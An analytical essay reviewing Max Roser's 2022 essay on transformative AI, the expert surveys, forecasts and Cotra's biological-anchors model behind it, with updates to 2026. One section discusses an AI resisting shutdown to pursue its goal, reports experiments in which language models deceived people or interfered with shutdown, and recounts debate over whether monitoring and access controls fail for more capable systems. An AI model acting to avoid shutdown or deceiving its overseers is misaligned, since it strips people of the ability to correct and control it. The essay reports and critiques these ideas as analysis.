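# Max Roser's 2022 Our World in Data essay on transformative AI

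## What the essay argues

In *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world*, Max Roser argues that AI could change the world as much as farming or industrial machinery did, perhaps within the lifetimes of today's readers or their children, and that the public should not leave its development to a handful of companies. Roser is an economist and the founder of Our World in Data, a website that publishes charts, data and articles on long-run changes in the world. The site published the essay on 15 December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which the essay does not mention.

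Most of the evidence is in two companion articles on the same site. *The brief history of artificial intelligence* (2022), published nine days before the essay, traces the growth in the computation used to train AI systems. *AI timelines* (2023) collects forecasts from surveys of AI researchers and from other sources. It is dated 7 February 2023, though Roser says in the text that he wrote it in November 2022.

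Anyone who quotes the essay needs to distinguish it from its two companion articles, because the essay itself gives the forecast in only a few sentences. Roser writes that most surveyed experts see "a real chance" of human-level AI within the next decades, and that some expect it much sooner, but he gives no year or survey figure. Ajeya Cotra, the researcher whose study of computing trends supplies the best-known date in the series, appears only in an endnote, which cites her for a definition. The essay is mainly about what such a technology would mean, and it relies largely on the companion articles for the claim that the technology may be coming.

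### Why the prospect is hard to take seriously

Roser begins by offering three explanations for why people find it hard to believe that AI could transform the world. One is that they underrate how fast technology changes the world. Hunter-gatherers from 20,000 years ago would be astonished by a passenger flight. For most of history, people grew old with the tools of their childhood, and only recent generations have seen unimaginable things become ordinary. Roser expanded on this two months later in Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023), which notes that about 2.4 million years passed between the first stone tools and the control of fire, and 66 years between the Wright brothers' first flight and the moon landing.

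Roser argues that films also make it hard to take transformative AI seriously. Most people first encountered thinking machines in films, so a forecast about them sounds like a forecast about vampires or werewolves. He replies that something can be common in science fiction and still be a plausible invention. People also fail to see how large the changes could be, because a future very unlike the present is hard to picture. In an endnote, Roser concedes that any detailed scenario has to make many other assumptions about the world, and so tends to sound "contrived, bizarre, or even silly".

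All this explains why someone might wrongly dismiss the idea, but it doesn't show that dismissing it is wrong. The history of flight shows that technology can remake the world, which few people doubt, but not whether AI is the next technology to do so. In his later article on technology, Roser explains more about how AI could have this effect. He argues that intelligence drives innovation, so intelligent machines could speed up everything else and fit decades of change into a year. Much of the later dispute depends on this argument, but in the essay Roser spends only one sentence on it, noting that human-level AI could also do research and develop new technologies.

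### Human-level AI and transformative AI

Roser offers two concepts to make the future easier to imagine. The first, human-level AI, is a machine, or a group of machines, that can carry out the same range of intellectual tasks as people. It could do the work of a translator, an accountant, a teacher, a therapist or a truck driver. Researchers who want a measurable definition set a share of tasks that the AI must be able to do. Roser's endnotes give 90% or 99% of all economically relevant tasks as typical, and a lower bar of all the tasks a person can do while working remotely at a computer.

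Comparing AI with people gives readers a familiar reference point, but in Roser's view it also hides how different the machines are. Computers have immense memories and process information very fast, and they surpassed the best human chess players long ago. A machine at least as good as people in every domain would therefore be far better in many of them, so the first "human-level" AI would in practice be superhuman.

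It would also fail in ways that no person would. Roser illustrates this with a photorealistic AI-generated picture of a brown horse running through a field on five legs, which the AI researcher François Chollet had published and which probably came from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The picture is now dated as an example of what image generators produce, but the wider point has held up better. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, two groups of authors with opposed forecasts for AI agree that systems may soon match experts on most existing benchmarks. They also agree that a system can do well on average and still, in the worst case, behave far worse than any person would. For example, they would not be surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

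Roser writes in the Our World in Data history that AI systems "are not yet able to produce long, coherent texts." That limit no longer holds. By 2026, AI agents were writing whole research papers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they tested such papers and expert reviewers firmly rejected them. But the reviewers were judging the papers as research, a standard few people would have thought to apply to a language model in 2022.

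Roser defines his other concept, transformative AI, only by its effect, not by comparison with humans. He uses the wording of Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI forecasting, who describes it as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". The two precedents on that scale are the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Roser traces both to general-purpose technologies, which change how people produce a wide range of goods and services. Steam power is the usual example. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, contrasts it with a better bread oven, which helps only bakers.

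Roser says the drawback of the definition is that it does not describe a machine anyone can picture. It also makes part of the case true by definition, since AI that did not transform the world would not count as transformative. The substantive claim is that some AI system will meet the definition before long, and the evidence for that is in the companion articles.

Roser thinks transformative AI could arrive without human-level AI. If machine minds differ greatly from human ones, a system might lack some human abilities and still transform the economy with the abilities it has. Human-level AI might then come later or never. This seems right, since steam engines transformed the economy even though none could do everything a labourer could. The essay's claim that human-level AI would "certainly" have a transformative impact is weaker. Roser reasons that an AI able to do most people's work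 would change millions of lives, but employers, regulators and customers might not hand that work over to it.

### The growth threshold and the pace of diffusion

An endnote gives a numerical definition of "transformative" from Cotra, who uses it for a change in software that brings growth in gross world product, the total output of the world's economies, to between 20% and 30% a year. Roser's Our World in Data article on timelines mentions a similar threshold from the researcher David Roodman, who asked whether world growth could exceed 30% a year within this century. An economy doubles in just under four years at 20% annual growth and in a little over two and a half at 30%. At 3%, roughly the usual rate of world growth, doubling takes more than 23 years.

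By that test, transformative AI had not arrived by late 2026. World output growth was nowhere near 20% a year, and in September Lambert (2026) called AI "a rounding error in everyday life" in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread slowly, like other general-purpose technologies. This is their explanation for why its effects on the economy lag behind its capabilities. They separate inventing methods, such as large language models, from making products with them, and both from adoption. Each stage has its own limits on speed. Narayanan lists some in a slide talk based on the essay, also called *AI as Normal Technology*: a product has to be reliable as well as capable, people take time to learn new tools, and organisations and laws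 have to change. Factories had to reorganise before electricity did much for them. Self-driving cars took two decades because safety limits how quickly developers can put more of them on the road to learn. So Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects to take decades, even if the methods improve very fast.

Their figures on use support the same conclusion. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but workers used it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, which implied a labour productivity gain of less than one percentage point.

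The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in 2025. It argues that the most eager users determine how fast AI spreads, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious ones, such as hospitals buying software to predict sepsis. People can start using language models without a purchasing committee's approval. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Its own forecast depends on adoption by governments, armed forces and above all the AI laboratories, rather than by the whole economy. If the laboratories can use AI to do AI research, each generation of systems helps to build the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The group expects this process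 to begin within two to ten years and to produce systems that can get around the remaining obstacles, for instance by helping officials to reduce bureaucracy.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September 2025. They say that having access to AI is not the same as using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users chose them on a given day. Surveys that find most doctors use AI count transcribing dictated notes as use. About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. On recursive self-improvement, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the bottlenecks lie outside the AI system, so a better design cannot remove them. They concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves such self-improvement.

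Narayanan and Kapoor have the better evidence on how people were using AI in 2024 and 2025, because they ask what people did with the tools and how often. Their statistics on doctors do not address the argument about the laboratories. The lack of explosive growth so far does not settle the matter either, because both sides predict ordinary growth until "strong AGI" exists, by which they mean systems that can do virtually everything the best people can, faster and more cheaply. In the Asterisk statement, which the two camps wrote together, they agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until then, and that strong AGI would not be normal at all if developers built and deployed it within a decade.

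The objection is less damaging to Roser's essay than its title suggests, because Narayanan and Kapoor do not dispute the scale of AI's impact. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, calls AI a transformative technology on the scale of the industrial revolution. Kapoor and colleagues repeated in November 2026 that AI is transformative, while holding that human and organisational change will set the pace. Their timescale of decades also fits Roser's phrase "our, or our children's, lifetimes". They reject the idea that a laboratory breakthrough would quickly remake the economy, and with it the idea that capability alone brings impact. Lambert writes that the comparison with the industrial revolution suits the size of the technical change, but that most people have so far received hardly any tangible new goods from it, and that the process could take a century.

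### What is at stake

Roser describes a very wide range of outcomes. People already use AI for political disinformation and mass surveillance, and AI systems also cause unintended harm. Dutch authorities relied on a system that wrongly accused an estimated 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, a scandal that brought down the government in 2021. More powerful systems could put large numbers of people out of work, concentrate wealth and power, or help autocrats watch and control their populations. The worst outcome Roser describes is a catastrophe in which humanity loses control of AI altogether. The essay gives much less space to the good outcomes, which include cleaner energy, better healthcare and machines that take over unpleasant work. Roser does not assign probabilities to these outcomes, but argues that the gap between the best and the worst is itself a reason to pay attention.

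In Roser's account, people could lose control of a powerful AI system because of the alignment problem, the difficulty of making such a system pursue what people actually want. They might give it a specific, perhaps very worthwhile, goal that leaves out something they care about. The AI researcher Stuart Russell attributes such omissions to "the impossibility of defining true human purposes correctly and completely". The system could then do harm by pursuing the goal as stated, even if it is neither malicious nor self-aware.

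Roser then argues that two obvious remedies may not work. Builders can prevent the harms they foresee by forbidding them, but they will not foresee all of them. People could also try to switch the system off, but a powerful system would know that they might, and that it could not reach its goal once off, so it would act to keep itself running. By the time anybody notices the damage, it may no longer be possible to stop the system or change its behaviour.

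The passage on the off switch is the best argued. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay on, even if nobody programs it to want to survive. But this reasoning applies only to a system that plans ahead, understands its own situation and ranks its goal above obeying its operators. Roser says that such an AI "will" seek to avoid being switched off, but the argument supports only "may". He also assumes, without arguing for it, that a powerful system with a reason to resist would have the means. For the claim that nobody can fully specify human purposes, he relies on Russell's authority. He doesn't address why a machine shrewd enough to foresee its own shutdown would take its instructions so literally. The usual answer is that a system can understand what people meant without acting on it.

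In the endnotes, Roser also discusses why anybody would build such a machine and how old the worry about it is. He writes that it could bring money and power as well as social benefits, and that a worldwide agreement to stop would be very hard to reach. Alan Turing raised the prospect of machines outthinking people in 1950, and in 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire.

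Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system that took commands too literally would fail in minor uses long before anybody trusted it with important ones. The AI Futures Project quotes this argument and replies with the example of Grok, the chatbot built into X. In July 2025, Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update that included an instruction to avoid political correctness. X took it down briefly, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it questions. The episode was far from catastrophic, but it shows a company skipping the careful trial period that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

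Further experiments in 2025 and 2026, many in staged settings, have shown language models deceiving people or interfering with attempts to shut them down. By November 2025 the two camps agreed, in the Asterisk statement, that nobody has solved alignment for current systems, that evaluations often miss the failures, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They disagree about how to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on controls other than alignment, such as monitoring systems and limiting what they can access. *AI 2027* accepts this approach for weaker systems but expects such controls to fail once AI is well beyond human ability, the case Roser describes.

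## The expert surveys and the Metaculus forecast

Roser bases the phrase "within the next decades" on figures in his Our World in Data article on AI timelines. He takes them from three surveys of AI researchers, a forecast by users of the website Metaculus, and Ajeya Cotra's study of computing trends.

### Three surveys of AI researchers

The newest of the three surveys dates from the summer of 2022. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, contacted about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. Their *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports 738 responses (17%). Roser uses the 356 complete answers to the question about human-level AI.

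That question was about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace's team told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury. The team also told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

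Half of the 356 gave a year before 2061 for a 50% chance of HLMI, and 90% gave a year within the next century. A few thought it would never happen. The team asked some respondents for probabilities instead of years, so Roser's colleague Charlie Giattino calculated a date for each person from the data. AI Impacts instead fitted a probability curve to each person's replies, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. That gave 2059, which the team later revised to 2060, so the two methods produce nearly the same date.

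*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2019 survey of authors at the same two conferences. The researchers received 524 responses and used 296 for the forecasts. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that, by 2060, machines would be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. In the earliest survey, from the summer of 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked when AI systems would be able to do 99% of the tasks people are paid for, at least as well as a typical human. Across all three surveys, more than half of the respondents gave at least a 50% chance of such AI by the end of the 2060s.

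Roser presents this agreement as support for the forecast, but it is a little suspicious. Doing 90% of tasks better than the median worker is much easier than doing every task better and more cheaply than people, so it should come sooner. Yet the 2019 and 2022 surveys produced almost the same date. Respondents may have been reporting a general impression that human-level AI was about 40 years away, without paying much attention to the definition.

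### What a 50% date means

A 50% date is the year by which a forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Someone who answers 2061 sees an even chance that HLMI will come later or never. The date alone does not show how likely the person thinks HLMI is in the next ten years. Roser reports in an endnote that respondents to the 2019 survey saw, on average, a 10% chance by 2035, a 50% chance by 2060 and a 90% chance by 2105. For a government deciding whether to prepare, the 10% date may matter more than the 50% one. Roser would like researchers to report higher thresholds too, such as 80%.

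Roser also sometimes implies that the surveys covered more than they did. He writes that the "huge majority" of experts see an even chance of AI with a transformative impact in the coming decades. But the three HLMI questions were about what machines could do, and Grace's team told respondents to disregard adoption. His conclusion therefore also depends on his separate claim that human-level AI would certainly transform the world.

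### How wording changes the answer

Roser warns readers not to make too much of the surveys, since experts in a technology are often poor at predicting its future. For example, Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that nobody would fly for 50 years, but he flew two years later. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), in which Grace and an earlier group of colleagues published the first edition of the survey, from 2016, discusses the same problem but gives some grounds for optimism about forecasting. Single breakthroughs are hard to predict, but long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been regular, and the average of many guesses tends to be more accurate than a typical guess.

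Another weakness is that the answers depend on how researchers phrase the question. In the "fixed-probability" version, they ask for the year in which HLMI reaches a 10%, 50% or 90% chance. In the "fixed-years" version, they ask how likely HLMI is within a given number of years, such as 10, 20 or 40. A consistent person would give matching answers, but people asked about fixed years expect HLMI later. In the 2016 survey, the 50% date was 2068 for the fixed-years version and 2054 for the fixed-probability version. In the 2019 survey, the dates were 2070 and 2050. Nobody knows which version produces better forecasts, so Grace's team combines them.

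The choice between "tasks" and "occupations" matters far more. Grace's team asked a smaller group about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 that group's 50% date was 2138, 77 years later than the date for HLMI. Roser reports this gap in his appendix and adds that the 2022 result was not yet available. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, later reported the 2022 result along with those of a 2023 survey.

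| Survey year | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap was therefore even wider in the survey behind Roser's main chart than in the one he cites. This gap is hard to justify, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause. One possible cause is the order of the questions, because people in the automation group first had to consider particular occupations, such as surgeon, and name one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Also, only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue undisturbed.

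The most serious problem with Roser's evidence is that a small change in the question's wording can move the typical expert's forecast for human-level AI from within the lifetime of today's young people to well after their deaths. The essay's more cautious phrase, "a real chance", is better supported, since even the automation group in 2016 gave a 10% chance within 20 years. The surveys also support Roser's conclusion that AI researchers do not dismiss very powerful AI as fantasy, but they are much weaker evidence for any particular date.

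### Adding up 1,128 people

Roser puts all his sources into one chart, which he says shows the forecasts of 1,128 people. They are 812 experts from the three surveys, 315 Metaculus forecasters and Cotra. This count makes the evidence look broader than it is. Some of the experts may appear twice, since the 2019 and 2022 surveys drew on the same conferences and AI Impacts made special arrangements for people who had taken part before. The Metaculus forecasters contribute a single combined estimate, and Cotra contributes a study.

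More importantly, the surveyed experts and the Metaculus users were forecasting different things. Since 2020, Metaculus users have been predicting the date of the first "general AI system" on the question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). According to Manifold's copy of the question, this must be a single software system that meets several criteria, including reliably passing a two-hour Turing test in which it exchanges text, images and audio with judges who are trying to identify it as a machine.

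Roser acknowledges that Cotra's system would change the world much more than this one. A current Metaculus forecast with 35 respondents gives an idea of the difference. They expect the world economy to be growing by about 7.4% a year five years after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. That would be extraordinary, but far below the 20% to 30% in Cotra's definition of transformative AI.

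Roser gives two different figures for how far the Metaculus forecast moved in 2022. In the text he writes that its expected date came forward by "about a decade" in the spring, after several impressive AI results. In an endnote he says it fell by 18 years, from 2058 in March to 2040 in July. The endnote is more useful because it gives dates. By either figure, the forecast moved a long way in a few months, which suggests that the forecasters had not held their earlier view very firmly.

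### The 2023 survey

AI researchers' forecasts changed much less than that between 2016 and 2022. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked 49 people from the 2016 survey the HLMI question again. The group's 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small to rule out chance.

In October 2023, Grace's team surveyed 2,778 researchers, about four times as many as the year before. ChatGPT had come out between the two surveys. The 50% date for HLMI was now 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey, and respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. Their 50% date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. The team had added four more publication venues, but people from the original two conferences gave similar answers, so the larger sample does not explain the change.

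The researchers' more specific forecasts have been mixed at best. They expected AI to produce publishable mathematical theorems in the 2040s at the earliest, about 20 years after it could write a bestselling novel. But in May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a well-known conjecture about the unit distance problem in geometry (Wiblin, 2026, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*).

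### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A newer source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025. The institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with "superforecasters", who have strong records of predicting world events.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey round from April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a system had to be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it also had to outperform 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050,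 with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never reaches agreement this century, so the experts' forecast implies only a 40% chance by 2050, half of the remaining 80%. The chance rises to about 60% by 2065, so a 50% date comparable with the others would fall between 2050 and 2065. This is later than the 2047 date from Grace and colleagues, even though the panel was forecasting a system that need not do any physical work.

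The institute had to correct how it reported an earlier result. In 2025, it described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each one as the best match. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, which the institute initially reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) rightly pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, defended the use of probabilities, arguing that forecasts of what a panel will conclude can stand in for forecasts of the event. But by December 2025 the institute had reworded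 the result as a predicted share of panelists, both in the report and in the post that launched the panel, *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI forecast from 2026 does not have this fault, because the institute asked for a probability.

Bouchard also complained that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress, including AI that could do about half of freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Murphy replied that panelists who expected less progress could still choose it as the closest match. The scenario no longer looks demanding, at least for software, because by July 2026, according to Wiblin, the best models often completed tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours.

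The panel has so far tended to underestimate short-term progress. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, as the institute notes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The test had only 15 problems, of which the model solved five, so this result is weak evidence on its own. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same tendency over 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The progress they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

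### Forecasts in late 2026

The Metaculus forecast that Roser reported as 2040 had moved to November 2030 by the second half of 2026. Forecasters gave a 25% chance by March 2028 and 75% by October 2036. The date has not moved steadily in one direction. Grace and colleagues cite a median of 2031 for 2025, and a page that Longterm Wiki saved in February 2026 shows April 2033.

Some people building AI systems expect AGI sooner. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away. He uses AGI to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) traces the forecast to an interview in The Wall Street Journal Magazine and gives the year as 2028 or 2029. Hassabis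 has a stake in the technology, but Todd's results are a reason not to dismiss his forecast because of it.

Some people still defend longer timelines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects to take decades, and the LEAP experts give a one-in-four chance that AGI will arrive after 2065, assuming it arrives this century. Wiblin, who presents the 80,000 Hours podcast, said in July 2026 that the year's evidence had shortened his timeline by about a year. He thought fully automated AI research could plausibly become possible in 2028, but saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s. He noted that some people in the industry still thought superintelligence was 15 to 25 years away.

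Wiblin traces the disagreement to four open questions. The first two are how many skills AI needs before it can improve itself without help, and whether current training methods can teach abilities such as original insight. The third is how far AI's gains carry over to messier work, since developers have mostly trained models on work that a computer can check, such as coding. On a new test that simulated a month of office work, the best model fully completed a task only about 3% of the time. The fourth is how much AI would speed up AI research by taking it over. The speedup could be modest because experiments need scarce computer chips. Wiblin expects that shortage to get worse around 2030, when the industry will already be using a large share of the chips the world makes and will find it harder to keep expanding at the same rate.

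## Cotra's biological anchors forecast

Roser's last source is a calculation rather than a poll. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020), who worked at the nonprofit Open Philanthropy, asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system ("TAI") and when a developer could afford that much. Because nobody had built such a system, she used quantities from biology, such as the brain's computation, as reference points.

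Cotra's study never got past the draft stage, and she called its numbers "very much in flux" in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that announced it. It still became influential. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* cites a 2023 survey about where people got their views on the timing of transformative AI. Cotra's study ranked second, behind respondents' own reasoning.

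### From the brain to a training run

Cotra's forecast starts from her central estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP) per second. She assumes that a transformative system would need about ten times as many, 10¹⁶ per second, because the designs available in 2020 were probably less efficient than the brain's. The brain estimate is uncertain, and Cotra calls the idea of measuring brain computation "conceptually fraught and empirically murky".

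That is only the cost of running the system. Training costs far more, because the system has to work through an enormous amount of experience. Cotra estimates the total with a formula:

Training computation = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the system performs per second of experience. P is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Cotra puts P at about 3 × 10¹⁴, assuming roughly the same ratio of computation to parameters as in existing neural networks. K × P^α is the number of training examples, which she estimates from experiments on smaller models. With α at about 0.8, a system with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples.

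H is the "effective horizon length", the amount of experience it takes to tell whether one version of the system does better than another. Feedback on next-word prediction is almost immediate, but someone learning a profession may wait years to find out whether they were right. Cotra's example is training a model to pick up new video games as fast as a person does. Assuming a horizon of one hour and a model smaller than a mouse's brain, she estimates that training would take 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about $200 million at 2020 prices. She was not surprised that nobody had paid for that.

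The horizon length, H, was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. She thought a transformative system would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution shaped that ability over many generations, which suggests a horizon of months or years. But developers might find shortcuts, such as having models imitate experts or breaking long chains of reasoning into short steps. She therefore considered three horizon lengths, along with three hypotheses that use other biological quantities.

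| Hypothesis | Reference point | Median training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to about age 32, times 1,000 | 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
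| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More computation than evolution used | – | 10% |

Cotra chose the weights by judgement and expected other people to choose differently. Each median comes from a distribution that spans many orders of magnitude. She cut off the low ends, reasoning that some company would probably have built the system if an already affordable amount of computation were enough. This raised the lifetime median to about 10²⁸.

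Finally, to turn computation into dates, Cotra projected how much a developer would spend on one training run, how much computation a dollar would buy, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is the chance that a developer could afford the required computation that year. In the 10% of cases where even evolution's computation is too little, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

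Her best guess was a median of about 2050. She also ran the model with the most conservative and the most aggressive assumptions she found plausible, and *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* sets out the results side by side:

| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Chance by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

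### Roser's two summaries

Roser describes Cotra's forecast carefully in Our World in Data's article on timelines. He writes that she saw a 50% chance of transformative AI becoming "possible and affordable" by 2050, and an appendix explains the main steps. He cites the range from 2040 to 2090 to show how uncertain she was, but it understates the uncertainty because both years are medians. Her best guess alone leaves a 20% chance that the technology does not arrive this century.

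Roser's summary in Our World in Data's history of AI is much looser. He writes that Cotra asked when the computation used to train an AI system "could match that of the human brain", and that the system would then match the brain's capabilities. By her estimate, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first 32 years. Training Google's language model PaLM, which Roser discusses in the same article, had already taken about 2.5 × 10²⁴, so his description, read literally, puts the threshold in the past. Cotra's medium-horizon hypothesis requires more than ten billion times as much computation as a brain performs in those 32 years, because she thought machines would need far more experience than a person gets.

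Roser also writes that Cotra saw a 50% probability that transformative AI "will be developed" by 2040. That year comes from her revised personal forecast in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), not from the model. Roser explains this in an endnote, which also gives the model's median of 2050, but the main text gives only 2040. A World Economic Forum reprint (2022) stated the forecast more strongly, saying that there "will likely be" such a system by then. Adding to the confusion, 2040 was also the median of the aggressive scenario in 2020.

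In the update, Cotra put the chance of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her main reason for the revision was that she now thought it would be enough to automate most of AI research, since the resulting systems could then help build the rest. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can, above all scientific research. She also found that her earlier estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 was too low by a factor of nearly ten.

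Roser values Cotra's forecast because it extends a long-run trend in training computation. That fairly describes the 2050 figure, but the 2040 figure is closer to a survey answer from one unusually well-informed person.

### Why growth outran the forecast

In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander looked back at the study in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. He relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared forecasts with data and projections from the research group Epoch AI. Crox graded Tom Davidson's later version of the model, which allowed for AI speeding up AI research and so moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Most of the criticisms apply to Cotra's original too.

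Cotra and Davidson's main error was underestimating the growth of effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. They expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Training computation alone grew 3.6-fold, enough to match their forecast without any improvement in algorithms. They were close on spending and the price of computation, but did not account for developers training their models for longer. Their large mistake was expecting algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, when they became about 200% more efficient, a tripling.

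A simplified calculation shows how this changes the date. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took roughly 10²³ FLOP, and the medium-horizon median is a little below 10³⁵, about twelve orders of magnitude more. If growth is constant, the number of years needed to close the gap is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor. That is about 22 years (12 ÷ 0.556) at 3.6-fold growth, or 2042, and about 12 years (12 ÷ 1.03) at 10.7-fold growth, or 2032. Correcting only the figure for algorithms gives about 13 years, so that input accounts for most of the difference. The full model covers all the hypotheses and does not hold growth constant. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version, the estimate for AGI was 2030.

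Cotra warned that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress. She relied mainly on one 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown about AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system. A 2019 system could match AlexNet's performance with 44 times less training computation, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress on transformative AI, because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a system that nobody has built. A reader commenting on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* noted that she had used a halving time of 2.5 years, and that newer data pointed to about one year.

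The adjustment added to the error but was not its main cause. A halving time of 16 months is an improvement of about 70% a year, still far below 200%. According to Alexander, later research found that measured progress is much slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, than on hard ones. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by then.

Newer evidence suggests that even 200% may be too low. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency was growing about sixfold a year. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outside estimates of their training computation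 had usually been too high.

This fits badly with Alexander's own summary that the improvement since 2020 "really has come from compute". Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so the two are hard to separate. But a chart of training computation like the one in Roser's history now omits much of what has been driving progress.

Kaplan's figure also gives a rough idea of where AI stands on Cotra's scale. If algorithms have improved three- to sixfold a year since 2020, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to one of between 7 × 10²⁸ and 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That range is well above the median for the lifetime hypothesis, to which Cotra gave only 5% weight, but still below the median for the short-horizon hypothesis.

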